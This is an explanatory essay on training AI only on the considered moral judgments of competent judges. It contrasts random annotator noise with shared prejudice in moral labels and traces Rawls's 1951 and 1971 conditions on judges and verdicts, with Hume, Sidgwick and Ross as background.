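# Training AI only on the considered moral judgments of competent judges

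## Moral labels and the two kinds of error in them

Training AI only on the considered moral judgments of competent judges is a proposal for filtering the data from which AI systems learn about right and wrong. Developers usually collect short descriptions of things people do, ask members of the public whether each act is wrong, and train a model to give the same answers. But people make moral mistakes, and a model trained to reproduce their answers learns some of those mistakes too. The proposal is to keep only the judgments that competent people make calmly, knowing the facts and with nothing to gain. The philosopher John Rawls described conditions like these in 1951.

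### How a model learns from verdicts

A label is a human verdict on a case, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", and an annotator is a person who supplies labels. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) described the basic method of training on labels, at a time when software could understand little of a story in plain English. Researchers reduce each dilemma to a list of features, such as how many lives are at risk and who was at fault, ask people for the morally correct decision, and fit a program to the answers. Language models can process the story itself, so researchers no longer need the list of features, but they still collect people's judgments and fit a model to them.

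For each story, the model produces a probability that the label is "wrong". Training compares this probability with the label an annotator gave, computes a penalty (commonly minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that label), and adjusts the model to reduce the penalty. Suppose five annotators label the same story and four of them choose "wrong". The average penalty is then lowest when the model's probability is 0.8, the share of annotators who chose "wrong", whether or not the act really was wrong.

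To test whether the model has learned anything general, developers keep some of the labelled cases out of training. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, suggest training on 90% of the cases and testing on the other 10%. The model's score is the proportion of held-out labels it predicts correctly.

A high score is evidence that the model can predict people's moral judgments, but much weaker evidence that it is right about morality, because the test labels come from the same sort of annotators as the training labels. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that agreement with the answers in the Moral Machine, an online game whose players chose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash, measures fit with the average opinions of one set of people. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*,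 compare this to arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would also predict their common mistakes, such as believing that multiplying always makes a number bigger, and nobody would call it good at maths. They make the same criticism of Delphi, a system that learned from large numbers of ordinary people's moral verdicts.

Current models do very well at this kind of prediction. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 moral cases to human annotators, three to a case, and to several language models. The three strongest models matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of cases, and the annotators agreed with one another about 88% of the time. Annotators and models also picked the moral principles behind a verdict of "wrong" from a list, and these reasons matched less well. The overlap between a person's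 choices and a model's averaged 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.42 between two people. Machidon and colleagues treat the majority label as a convenient point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth". That caution matters most where people are unanimous, because *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models follow human verdicts closely when consensus is high. If a consensus is mistaken, a model will probably reproduce the mistake and still score well.

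### A misread story and a shared prejudice

Labels can be wrong for different reasons, as an invented case shows. A landlady turns away a couple because they come from the hill villages, though they can easily pay the rent. Assume for now that this is wrong. In one town, nobody is prejudiced against hill people. Four of the five annotators there label the act "wrong". The fifth, at the end of a long shift, skims the story, thinks the couple could not pay, and answers "not wrong". In a second town, nearly everyone grows up believing that hill people make bad neighbours. All five annotators there are rested, read every word, and answer "not wrong".

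The fifth annotator's slip is noise, which varies from one annotator or occasion to another and so tends to cancel out in an average. The second town's verdict is a shared error, which most judges make in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction between random disagreement, caused by passing inattention or fatigue, and systematic disagreement, caused by stable biases or unclear instructions. It adds that annotators sometimes give different answers that are all valid, which matters a good deal for moral labels. Disagreement therefore suggests noise but doesn't prove it.

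The effect of averaging is easy to compute. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, work it out for people who label images. Let φ be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator gets a particular case wrong, and let an odd number n of annotators answer independently. The majority is wrong with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) φᵏ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summing over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) counts the ways of picking k annotators out of n. With φ at 0.2, as it might be in the first town, one annotator errs 20% of the time, a majority of five about 6% and a majority of eleven about 1%. With φ at 0.8, a fair guess for the second town, the figures run the other way: 80%, then 94%, then 99%. Extra votes help only while φ stays below one half. Liao and colleagues simply assume that it does, which is reasonable enough for deciding whether a photograph shows a pedestrian.

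For moral questions the assumption can fail badly. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 4% of American adults approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Approval is not quite the same as a moral verdict, but the same arithmetic applies. Five annotators chosen at random from the 1958 public would have produced a majority in favour about six times in ten thousand.

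Conitzer and colleagues hoped that a model might end up morally better than any individual, because one person's peculiar mistakes would cancel out in the aggregate. Good experimental evidence supports this for noise, in the training process itself as well as in vote counting. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 study of strong models that learn from weaker models' labels, includes a test on science questions with known answers. The researchers made two equally accurate sets of flawed labels. They took the mistakes in one set from a simpler model that the student model could imitate exactly, and made those in the other by flipping correct labels at random. The student that learned from random flips became substantially more accurate than its labels, while the student that learned from imitable mistakes hardly improved on its teacher and copied many of the errors. In a further experiment,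 the researchers flipped only the labels of the longest questions, and students learned that simple rule much faster than they learned a weaker model's ordinary mistakes.

A prejudice is also a simple rule, such as "If the person turned away comes from the hills, answer 'not wrong.'" A model should learn such a rule easily, though the experiments used questions with an answer key and did not test prejudice. The held-out test makes this worse, because a model that had shed the second town's prejudice would lose marks on every test case about hill people.

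### Why scatter is easier to see

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the difference with a target at a shooting range. The front of the target shows both how widely the shots scatter and how far they fall from the bull's-eye. The back shows only the scatter, so a tight cluster in the wrong place looks the same as a tight cluster in the right one. Someone collecting moral labels can likewise see how much the labels vary but not how far they are from correct. The first town's labels therefore look slightly untidy, and the second town's look perfect.

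In fields with an answer key, we can measure the errors that judges share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on legal questions and found that, when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. These figures do not transfer to people's moral judgments, but they show how much error a consensus can contain, and none of that error would have been visible without the answer key.

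Researchers who annotate data for other purposes have had the same problem. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns social scientists that annotation errors can bias their results even when annotator agreement is high. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, keeps two explanations of any agreement open as new judgments come in: that the label is correct, and that the judges share a bias.

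### Three places to put a filter

A filter is a rule for choosing whose verdicts, or which of their verdicts, go into the training data. It can select based on the person judging, the circumstances of judging, or the verdict itself, and this determines which errors it can catch.

Selecting people is the obvious remedy for careless, ignorant or dishonest annotators, but a lot depends on how the developer recognises a good judge. Liao and colleagues describe earlier work that removes bad-faith workers, identifying them by their repeated disagreement with others. That is sensible in the first town, but in the second it would remove the one resident who kept insisting that the landlady had done wrong. A test that doesn't depend on other people's verdicts, such as one of general knowledge or the ability to follow an argument, wouldn't exclude that resident for disagreeing. But such a test helps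 against the prejudice only if people who pass it are less prejudiced than their neighbours, which is a factual question that can be investigated.

Even an excellent judge can reach bad verdicts in poor conditions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon whom the hospital woke at 3 a.m. to choose which patient would receive a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had only a few minutes, could not read the charts, and presumably liked some of the patients better than others. The same surgeon might well choose differently at a desk the next afternoon. Fatigue also affects ordinary annotation. Liao and colleagues found that continuous work within a shift helped predict which responses would disagree with the majority. Because they compared responses with the majority's, however, they could not detect mistakes that most workers shared.

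Better circumstances would correct the tired annotator's errors in the first town. They might also reduce the prejudice in the second town, though rest and quiet alone would not. The prejudice would have to rest on a false belief, such as that hill people never pay their rent, and the developer would have to supply the true figures.

How a developer presents cases to annotators can also turn one kind of error into the other. People's verdicts shift with the wording of a case and the order in which they read several cases, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that a system meant to mirror human judgment would have to copy these shifts. A shift caused by wording is a shared error if every annotator reads the same wording, but if the developer randomly assigns different wordings to different annotators, much of the shift becomes scatter, which averaging can reduce.

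Selecting labels by their verdicts is easy because the developer doesn't need to know anything about the annotators or the state they were in. The usual method is an agreement filter, which keeps a label only if enough annotators gave the same verdict. It would catch the first town's misreading, provided the developer asked several people, but it would keep the second town's unanimous label. A developer could instead drop verdicts that clash with the annotator's own verdicts on similar cases. For example, a resident of the second town might condemn landladies for turning away people from the coast but not for turning away people from the hills, and would need to justify the difference. This method can catch an error that all the annotators share, but someone must first decide that the two cases are alike, and the prejudice consists largely in denying that they are.

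### What "error" can mean

So far we have assumed that the landlady's conduct is wrong. Moral realists, who hold that moral claims report facts and are true or false regardless of anyone's customs, can explain the second town's error simply by saying that its verdict is false. LaCroix and Luccioni object that AI researchers who score systems for morality take realism for granted, although philosophers dispute it. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others hold that all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that without moral facts, there is nothing to test a system's morality against. This is a problem for any claim that a score measures how moral a system is. It is less of a problem for the more modest claim that some verdicts are worse than others, which can be explained without moral facts.

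On this second account, an error is a verdict that the judge would withdraw by their own standards. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg observe that most people, including many who reject moral realism, agree that moral judgments should not rest on ignorance, confusion or bias. People cite these faults when they criticise one another. The faults are therefore distortions "even according to people who are subject to them", and correcting for them imposes no outside standard. In *Fallibility without Facts*, Gamester (2021) develops this idea for philosophers who think that moral judgments express attitudes. He starts from Simon Blackburn's suggestion that people who worry they are mistaken are worrying that their view would not survive if they had more of the qualities they already admire in a judge, such as information, imagination and coherence.

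The two accounts differ over the most stubborn moral views. One resident of the second town thinks badly of hill people because she believes they do not pay their rent, and she changes her mind when she sees the records. Another has seen the records, has thought about the matter for years, and would keep his low opinion of them through every change he would count as an improvement. The realist can say that both began in error, but by their own standards only the first did. Gamester takes this difficulty seriously, since it seems coherent to suppose that a view might survive every improvement and still be mistaken. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, adds the awkward consequence that I can think other people fundamentally wrong about morality, but never myself. Gamester replies that where two reasonable outlooks conflict fundamentally, there may be no determinate answer as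 to which is correct, though this leaves open whether the second resident's outlook is reasonable.

The purpose of a filter depends on which of these accounts we choose. If error means a verdict people would take back, then giving them time, facts and quiet is an almost direct way to find their errors. If error means getting the truth wrong, using the same conditions relies on the assumption that calm, informed people do so less often, and an entire population of such people could still be wrong.

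Misread stories are cheaper to find than shared prejudices, so developers have a financial incentive to focus on them. A developer can find the misread story just by collecting a few more labels and looking for the odd one out. Finding the town's prejudice requires a standard from outside the town, or working out what its residents would say after changes they have never undergone. The question for any filter, from Rawls's to the newest, is therefore whether it removes the errors that matter or only those that are easy to detect.

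## Rawls's competent judges and considered judgments, 1951

Philosophers proposed filters on judgment long before anyone collected labels for training AI. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume took the standard for the arts to be the joint verdict of a few good critics, people with strong sense and delicate feeling who have practised, compared many works and rid themselves of prejudice. They must also judge with a calm mind and full attention, much as someone with a fever should not judge flavours. Hume admitted that such critics are rare and hard to tell from pretenders. He retold a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects leather and the other iron, and everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom. Moral disputes have no such physical evidence to show which judges were right, so a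 great deal depends on choosing the judges well.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, tested moral propositions instead of people. For Sidgwick, a proposition is as certain as it can be if its terms are clear, it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, it is consistent with whatever else seems self-evident, and nobody who is equally likely to be right denies it. He found that the rules of everyday morality mostly fail this test, because people agree on them only while they stay vague. W. D. Ross, in the 1930s, trusted everyday convictions more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains that Ross treated the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, as sense perceptions are the data of a natural science. On this view, a philosopher may discard a conviction as an illusion only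 when it conflicts with others that survive reflection better.

John Rawls also began from a comparison with science, treating moral judgments as data and looking for principles that would fit them as laws fit observations. *John Rawls*, an intellectual biography that draws on his private papers, traces the comparison to the logical positivists, who took science as their model of knowledge. Rawls's 1950 Princeton dissertation, *A Study in the Grounds of Ethical Knowledge*, dealt with judgments of people's moral worth. His first article grew out of it, as Alican notes in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics* (2017), though the article's principles concern the justice of actions.

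In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), Rawls asks whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people's conflicting interests, at least in some cases. If there is, he thinks, moral knowledge is objective, whether or not moral facts exist as special entities and even if customs vary around the world. His model is inductive logic, the study of how far evidence supports a belief. Philosophers look for its rules by examining the inferences that sensible people already trust, and Rawls proposes to look for moral principles in the same way. This lets him set aside the dispute between moral realists and their opponents, but he needs a way to pick out the moral judgments worth examining.

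### Who is fit to judge

Rawls gives a competent moral judge four characteristics: intelligence, knowledge, reasonableness and sympathy. Intelligence here means whatever intelligence tests measure, and a normal amount is enough, because he assumes that moral insight isn't limited to brilliant people. A judge must know the particular facts of the case, and as much about the world and the usual results of common actions as one can expect an average intelligent person to know. Rawls's judges are real people, and many should qualify. The standard is much lower than the one for the critics Hume describes or for the ideal observer, the fully informed and impartial imagined judge that Roderick Firth described in 1952.

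For Rawls, a reasonable person decides what to believe on the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides of a moral question, and will reconsider an opinion when someone offers new evidence or arguments. A reasonable person also knows their own leanings, or tries to, and makes allowance for them. Rawls contrasts this with people who don't notice their prejudices and people who notice them but give up, thinking that prejudice will decide the matter in the end whatever they do.

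Rawls uses "sympathy" to mean a kind of knowledge. If a nurse who works nights wants quiet during the day and a neighbour teaches the trumpet at home, a judge has to know what sleep and music are worth to the people who want them. The best way to know is to have wanted such things oneself. Nobody has lived every kind of life, so the judge must imagine the rest, without assuming that their own preferences show what something is worth to someone else. The judge then considers all the conflicting interests together and gives each one the care they would give it if it were their own.

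Rawls insists on defining competent judges without reference to what they decide. He wants to be able to say that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges' decisions agree with it. If accepting the principle were what made them competent, the argument would be circular. He also refuses to treat membership of a race, class or institution as a qualification. He says ideologies do that by crediting one group with a monopoly on truth and justice, although belonging to the group has no known connection with gaining knowledge. Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness do have such a connection, and people everywhere can have them.

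This rule protects dissenters, because Rawls's definition gives no ground for removing the one resident of the prejudiced second town who thought the landlady had done wrong. It also gives some grounds for removing the other residents. The knowledge requirement doesn't exclude them, since the "average intelligent person" of that town believes that hill people make bad neighbours. But a resident who refuses to look at the rent records could be removed because he is not letting evidence settle his beliefs.

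Applying the definition is harder. Tests exist for intelligence and general knowledge, but someone has to decide whether a resident has imagined what a room means to the couple from the hills. If the person choosing the judges infers a lack of sympathy from the verdict "not wrong", then the verdict determines who counts as competent after all. Rawls concedes that his criteria are vague and that many people would be borderline. He thinks we can still recognise competent judges, because they are the people we would want to decide a case that affected our own interests. That is plausible, but the residents of the second town would mostly choose one another.

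### Seven conditions on a verdict

Competent people can still decide badly, so Rawls keeps only their considered judgments. A judgment must meet seven conditions to count as considered. Rawls had shortened the list of conditions by 1971.

| Condition | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge is immune from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict, such as punishment. | Fear is a known obstacle to deciding justly. |
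| The judge does not stand to gain from the verdict in any immediate and personal way. | So is partiality. |
| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult. | People are familiar with such problems and have had a chance to reflect on them. |
| The judge has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side. | Without the facts, only luck produces a just decision. |
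| The judge feels certain of the verdict. | Verdicts that feel correct are more worth studying than ones that seem confused even to the people who gave them. |
| Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way. | It is unreasonable to be confident of a verdict on which competent people disagree. |
| The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. | A verdict that a principle produced is no honest test of that principle. |

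Rawls says that some requirements serve only to prevent circularity and that the others select the verdicts most likely to be correct. He doesn't say which are which, but his reasons make it fairly clear that only the ban on consciously applying principles is meant to prevent circularity. If a judge settled every case by asking which outcome would produce the most happiness, the verdicts would fit the principle of greatest happiness perfectly, but that fit would not be evidence that the principle is right.

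The ban excludes verdicts that a moral philosopher derives from a theory, however carefully. It still allows a judge to investigate for weeks, think through the effects of different decisions and even rely on a common-sense rule such as "keep your promises". Rawls calls the resulting verdict intuitive, but he does not mean impulsive. Excluding the philosopher's verdicts does not make the remaining ones more accurate, and if the philosopher's theory happened to be true, the ban would exclude some of the best judgments available. Rawls accepts that loss because he needs evidence independent of the principles he means to test.

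Rawls requires that the parties be real, that the judge have nothing at stake, and that everyone get a hearing. These conditions resemble those of a courtroom, and Rawls asks his readers to picture people bringing their claims before a court that is ethical, not legal. Paying strangers a few cents to label a paragraph is very different. The requirement of real cases alone would rule out most moral labels, since annotators usually read short descriptions written for the task.

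Such a court would easily correct a careless annotator who misread the story and thought the couple could not pay. It would also do something to counter the prejudice, because the couple could speak and show their rent book. A resident who thinks poorly of hill people because he believes they don't pay would have to confront that evidence, with time to think about it. Of all the conditions, the inquiry in which all sides are heard probably does the most to correct errors that a whole community shares, because it brings in information from outside it.

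The ban on personal gain is a weaker safeguard. It would disqualify another landlord who turns hill people away and wants to be told that this is fine. But it might not disqualify the other residents of the town, who may share an interest in keeping scarce rooms for their own people even though none of them gains much, or immediately, from one verdict about one landlady. Rawls does say that the judge must be immune from *all* the reasonably foreseeable consequences, which, read strictly, might exclude the whole town. However, the only consequence he mentions is punishment, and a rule that excluded everyone in a favoured group would leave very few judges.

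Felt certainty is an even worse guide where a prejudice is common. Rawls calls the feeling certitude and distinguishes it from certainty, which is a relation between a proposition and its evidence. He therefore claims only that confident people's verdicts are better to study, not that they are right. That seems correct when people are unsure because of ordinary confusion. But Sidgwick had warned that hearing an opinion often enough makes it look self-evident. Residents who have never questioned what they heard about hill people will feel certain, so their verdicts will pass Rawls's certitude test, while the verdict of a resident who has begun to wonder will fail it.

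### Agreement as part of the definition

The stability condition excludes verdicts when competent judges decide similar cases one way today and another way tomorrow, which removes a good deal of noise. It also excludes verdicts when the judges disagree with one another. Rawls sets no threshold. He says that stability must hold "by and large", and he gives an extreme case in which a third of the judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and the rest don't know.

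Alican points out that, on this definition, it makes no sense to ask whether the considered judgments of competent people differ between cultures, because a judgment on which they differ doesn't count as considered. He uses the term "sensible moral judgment" for one that meets every condition except stability. He doubts that competent judges from different nations and periods would share all their sensible judgments, and even those from the same nation and period probably would not. If the procedure discards whatever they disagree about, he argues, it can justify "only, or mostly, what is widely accepted anyway."

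Whether the stability requirement removes a local prejudice or entrenches it depends on where the judges come from. If they all live in the second town, the verdict in the landlady's favour is stable and enters the data. If half of them come from the first town, where nobody shares the prejudice, the two halves disagree and the case is dropped. Losing the prejudiced verdict is an improvement, but the correct verdict is lost too. If only a few judges are free of the prejudice, the judges still agree "by and large", so the prejudiced verdict enters the data and the few who are right count as exceptions.

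Rawls asks for agreement across times and places, which suggests that he wanted a wide pool of judges. He grants that moral codes obviously vary, but says this doesn't show that competent people have nothing in common when they judge under good conditions. He thinks the only way to find out is to propose principles and see whether they fit their judgments.

### Fitting principles to verdicts

An explication is a set of principles that reproduces the considered judgments. Rawls defines it strictly. Take a group of competent judges and their considered judgments on a set of cases. The principles are an explication if any competent person who applied them intelligently and consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdict on every one. Written as a formula, with R for the set of cases, v(c) for the considered judgment on case c and P(c) for the verdict that the principles yield, the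 requirement is

P(c) = v(c) for every c in R.

The principles fall short if they yield a different verdict on some case, or no verdict at all.

Rawls's method resembles fitting a model to labelled data. He starts with cases and the verdicts people have reached on them, then looks for principles that would yield the same verdicts. He also guards against something like overfitting. He wants as few principles as possible and says that nothing is gained by having a separate principle for each case, just as a developer gains nothing from a model that has memorised its training examples. He expects that individual leanings will tend to cancel out once an explication covers many people's judgments on a wide variety of cases. As with labels, this averaging does not remove a leaning that nearly everyone has.

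A model trained on labels that disagree reproduces the disagreement as a probability, whereas an explication gives a verdict without a probability. The stability condition should already have removed the cases on which competent judges disagree.

A bigger difference is that Rawls requires principles that can be stated in ordinary language and that a person with no training in logic or mathematics can grasp and apply. A considered judgment, as he describes it, states only that one interest should come first given certain facts and interests, without including any reasons. The principles are supposed to supply those reasons, so that a person can judge whether they are good ones. A neural network stores whatever rule it has learned as a large collection of numbers, so it might match every judgment in the set without giving anyone a principle to accept or reject. The developers of Delphi, who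 later appealed to Rawls's paper, trained a network of this kind.

### Four tests, and the Inquisition

Rawls treats fitting the judges' verdicts as only the first of four tests for principles. He values it because principles that fit the mature convictions of competent people are more likely to capture moral insight, if there is such a thing, than principles that somebody makes up. He adds that we would have little confidence in principles that happened to fit the judgments of people under severe emotional or physical strain.

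A principle passes the second test if it proves able to win over competent judges without pressure, as they freely discuss and criticise it and compare it with their own considered judgments. Rawls hopes that opinion will gradually converge. The third test requires the principle to help with new questions and with those on which people are still divided. His example is the justification of punishment, which had long troubled philosophers. A principle would gain a lot of credit if it settled the matter to the satisfaction of nearly all competent judges. The fourth test concerns conflicts between a principle and the considered judgments themselves, and is discussed below.

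The test on unsettled questions resembles testing a model on held-out cases, and Rawls compares it to the way a scientific theory gains support by predicting unknown facts. But unlike held-out cases, which come with labels, Rawls's hard cases have no settled verdict to match. People apply the principle to a hard case, argue about the resulting answer, and then decide whether they can accept it. They may end up with a view that none of them held before, and scoring against existing labels could not reward that.

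This partly answers Alican, since principles fitted to easy cases could resolve difficult ones. But Alican points out that the result must again be acceptable to all or nearly all competent judges, which he regards as a second stability requirement. A principle that sided with a small minority against a confident majority would be unlikely to meet it.

Rawls ends with an example. He proposes seven principles for deciding between conflicting claims, and two of them matter most here. Under one, every claim deserves at first sight to be satisfied, and may be refused only because it would interfere with another claim. Under the other, nobody may refuse one claim for the sake of another without evidence that makes it reasonable to expect the first to interfere directly and substantially with the second.

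The Inquisition defended itself by arguing that heretics increased the number of the damned and so injured other people's most important interest, their salvation. That would be a weighty reason if it were true, but no evidence supports it that would satisfy the ordinary rules of inductive reasoning, so the persecution was unjust by the principle about evidence. Rawls argues that an institution that punished people for believing anything without evidence would also be unjust, because an unsupported belief does not necessarily affect anybody else. Scientists work for years on hypotheses they can't yet support, and many religious believers say openly that their faith goes beyond the evidence. Rawls concludes that people may believe what they see fit, but need strong evidence for a belief if they act on it in a way that affects other people's interests.

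It's a neat result, but a weak test of the method. Rawls says he chose a question on which moralists and jurists had already reached a settled answer, and hardly any reader in 1951 would have defended the Inquisition. The example shows that his principles can reproduce an accepted verdict and organise the reasons for it, but not that they can correct a verdict that competent people still gave. He also didn't collect any judgments. He offers the principles as an explication and hopes they will pass the tests. Weithman (2009), in a review of Rawls's *A Brief Inquiry into the Meaning of Sin & Faith*, relates that Rawls came to treat freedom of conscience as one of his "fixed points" after studying the Inquisition's history. If it was already fixed when he wrote the article, he would presumably have given up any principle that conflicted with it.

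The error in the example is also the easier kind to deal with, because the inquisitors' argument depends on a claim for which they had no evidence. The same principle would deal with a landlady who refuses hill people because she thinks they won't pay. It is less clear how it would deal with one who knows they pay but refuses them because her neighbours dislike them. Rawls defines an interest broadly, as any need, want or liking for some good, so the neighbours can probably claim one too. Another of his principles ranks claims by the needs and wants that the good ordinarily serves, and under that principle the couple's need for a room should win easily. But people who share the neighbours' dislike might not agree about what a room in their street is for.

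Rawls says readers should think of the whole procedure as a justification in reverse. If someone challenges a decision, the decision-maker shows that the principles support it and then that the principles pass the tests. If the challenger still isn't satisfied, the decision-maker describes the judges and the conditions under which they judged, and says that nobody could prefer the verdicts of ignorant, unintelligent or mentally ill people. The justification therefore ultimately depends on the filter. But this last step only compares the judges' verdicts with obviously bad ones, and calm, informed people could do better than that and still share a serious mistake.

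Rawls replies that anyone who wants more expects too much, since we also use the rules of evidence without being able to derive them from anything more certain. That is a fair reply, but he takes the comparison further. He says that the progress of science is evidence of our capacity to tell truth from falsehood, and that successful explications would be evidence of a similar capacity in ethics. The two kinds of success are not much alike. A bad rule of evidence eventually leads to failed predictions, whoever believes in it, while people who share a prejudice will go on accepting the results of a principle that fits it.

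### Where verdicts come from, and when a principle can overturn them

Rawls judges an explication only by whether its principles, if someone consciously adopted them, would lead to the same considered judgments. It is not a theory about what causes those judgments. They might come from an intuition of special moral properties, or from emotional attitudes that have their own psychological and social causes. Rawls calls questions about their origin interesting but irrelevant to the method.

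This is a little surprising, because the filter selects judgments largely by their causes. Rawls excludes verdicts that fear, self-interest or ignorance may have produced, because those causes tend to produce bad ones. He doesn't examine whatever shaped the judge's outlook before the case came up. Rawls never draws this distinction himself, but it describes fairly well the judgments his conditions exclude. An annotator who is frightened, bribed or in a hurry fails them, but a resident who is honest, rested and sure of himself may well pass even if he learned as a child to look down on hill people.

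Rawls's forerunners Sidgwick and Ross were warier on this point, because both thought that learning where a conviction came from can be a reason to drop it. Sidgwick compared moral rules with etiquette. People often see at a glance what is polite as clearly as they see what is right, although only custom makes it polite. He observed that other people's morality usually looks partly conventional to us, so we should suspect that ours is too. Ross respected inherited convictions because he thought they carried "the moral reflection of many generations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But he also thought that research into their history might show that some of our strongest repulsions are left over from forgotten systems of totems and fetishes.

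In his fourth test of a principle, Rawls grants that even the considered judgments of competent judges may contain "certain deviations, or confusions". He looks for these by comparing the judgments with principles that have passed the other three tests. If a judgment conflicts with such a principle and the judges feel, on reflection, that the judgment is mistaken, the principle stands. His example is the rule that we should not condemn people for characteristics they would have had even if they had chosen otherwise. People often break this rule when they judge someone's character, and they frequently take the judgment back when somebody points this out. Rawls says it would be desirable to find the cause of the mistake as well, such as a false belief about the facts or an admittedly narrow bias, but he doesn't require it.

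For Rawls, a complete explication therefore has to cover all the considered judgments except those that the principles have persuaded the judges to give up. A philosopher can't save a principle just by dismissing the judgments that conflict with it, because the judges themselves have to feel that they were wrong. Before that, the principle must have fitted most of the judgments, won acceptance in open discussion and proved useful on hard questions.

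Ordinary training on labels has no such step, because it adjusts the model to fit the labels and never revises them. That is right if the label is sound. But if the model has learned a sensible rule from the other cases and the label mistakenly departs from it, training pushes the model towards the mistake. To imitate Rawls, a developer would have to explain the conflict to the people who supplied the labels, in words they could understand, and let them change their minds.

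The rule in Rawls's example applies almost directly to the second town, since nobody chooses to be born in the hills. Suppose the residents accept the rule and follow it when they judge one another, and a visitor tells them that they break it when they side with the landlady. Some will probably be embarrassed and withdraw their verdict. Others may answer that the rule is sound but that hill people choose to live as they do, which is a factual claim that someone can check. The hardest case is a resident who has seen all the evidence and decides that the rule was never meant for hill people. If nearly all the competent judges in the town agree on reflection, the visitor has no further objection to make under the fourth test.

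## Reflective equilibrium and the charge of shared prejudice, 1971–2010

Rawls returned to the filter twenty years later in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a book mainly about how a society should distribute rights and wealth. He spends only about a page on considered judgments. He sets aside verdicts that people give hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from them, and keeps those given in circumstances where the common excuses for a mistake don't apply. He presumes that the person judging has the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly, "or at least, not the desire not to". He adds that the same conditions favour good judgment on any subject, not only ethics.

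### From seven conditions to three

The new list is much shorter than the one in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*.

| Condition in 1951 | What happens to it in 1971 |
|---|---|
| The judge is immune from the consequences of the verdict. | Rawls excludes verdicts that people give when frightened, and now also when upset. |
| The judge does not stand to gain in any immediate and personal way. | Rawls keeps this in broader words. The judge must not stand to gain "one way or the other". |
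| The case is a real and preferably ordinary conflict of interests. | Absent. |
| The judge has inquired into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a hearing. | Absent as a separate condition. The judge needs the ability and opportunity to decide correctly. |
| The judge feels certain. | Rawls keeps this, and excludes hesitant verdicts. |
| Competent judges at other times and places agree. | Absent. |
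| The judge did not consciously apply ethical principles. | Absent. People may now revise a verdict to fit a principle. |

Rawls also stops defining a class of competent judges. He supposes everyone has a complete moral outlook, and compares the philosopher's work to a linguist's. A linguist can learn a great deal about English from one fluent speaker's sense of which sentences are well formed, and Rawls thinks an account of one educated person's sense of justice would be a good start. He says that, for the purposes of the book, his own views and the reader's are the only ones that count.

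The comparison with grammar also allows principles to be more complex. In 1951 Rawls required principles that an average person could grasp and apply. In 1971 he expects them to go well beyond everyday rules, as the rules of grammar do, and says that they may eventually need fairly sophisticated mathematics. That makes his principles a little more like a trained neural network, although he still wants them stated clearly.

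Fear, distress and private gain vary from person to person, so the shorter list still removes much of the noise. But it no longer requires the judge in the second town to look at the couple's rent book or listen to them, and that was the condition most likely to correct an error the whole town shared. Losing the agreement condition has mixed effects. Because the list no longer requires a general verdict, the one resident who thinks the landlady did wrong no longer counts as an exception, but a prejudiced resident also need not worry that people in the first town disagree.

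### Adjusting verdicts and principles to each other

Rawls accepts that judgments made under good conditions can still be distorted, and he relies on a later stage to correct them. He imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing whether they are rich or poor, talented or not. He compares the principles they would choose with our considered judgments. Where the two conflict, we can revise either the description of the imagined choice or the judgment, and we go back and forth until the principles and judgments agree. Rawls calls the result reflective equilibrium.

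Rawls gives some judgments more weight than others in this process. He says we are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, because we have examined the question carefully and reached what we believe is an impartial view. He treats these convictions as "provisional fixed points" that any theory must fit, though even they can change. We are much less sure how wealth should be distributed, so we may rely on the theory there.

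In 1951 Rawls let a principle overturn a considered judgment only after the principle had passed three other tests. His 1971 book sets a looser standard, under which a person who meets an appealing account of their own sense of justice may simply revise the judgments that don't fit it. Rawls thinks this especially likely if the person finds an explanation for the misfit that undermines their confidence in the original judgment. A resident of the second town, for example, might realise that she dislikes hill people only because her grandmother did. In 1951 Rawls had called the causes of a judgment irrelevant to his method, but here they can lead a person to revise it.

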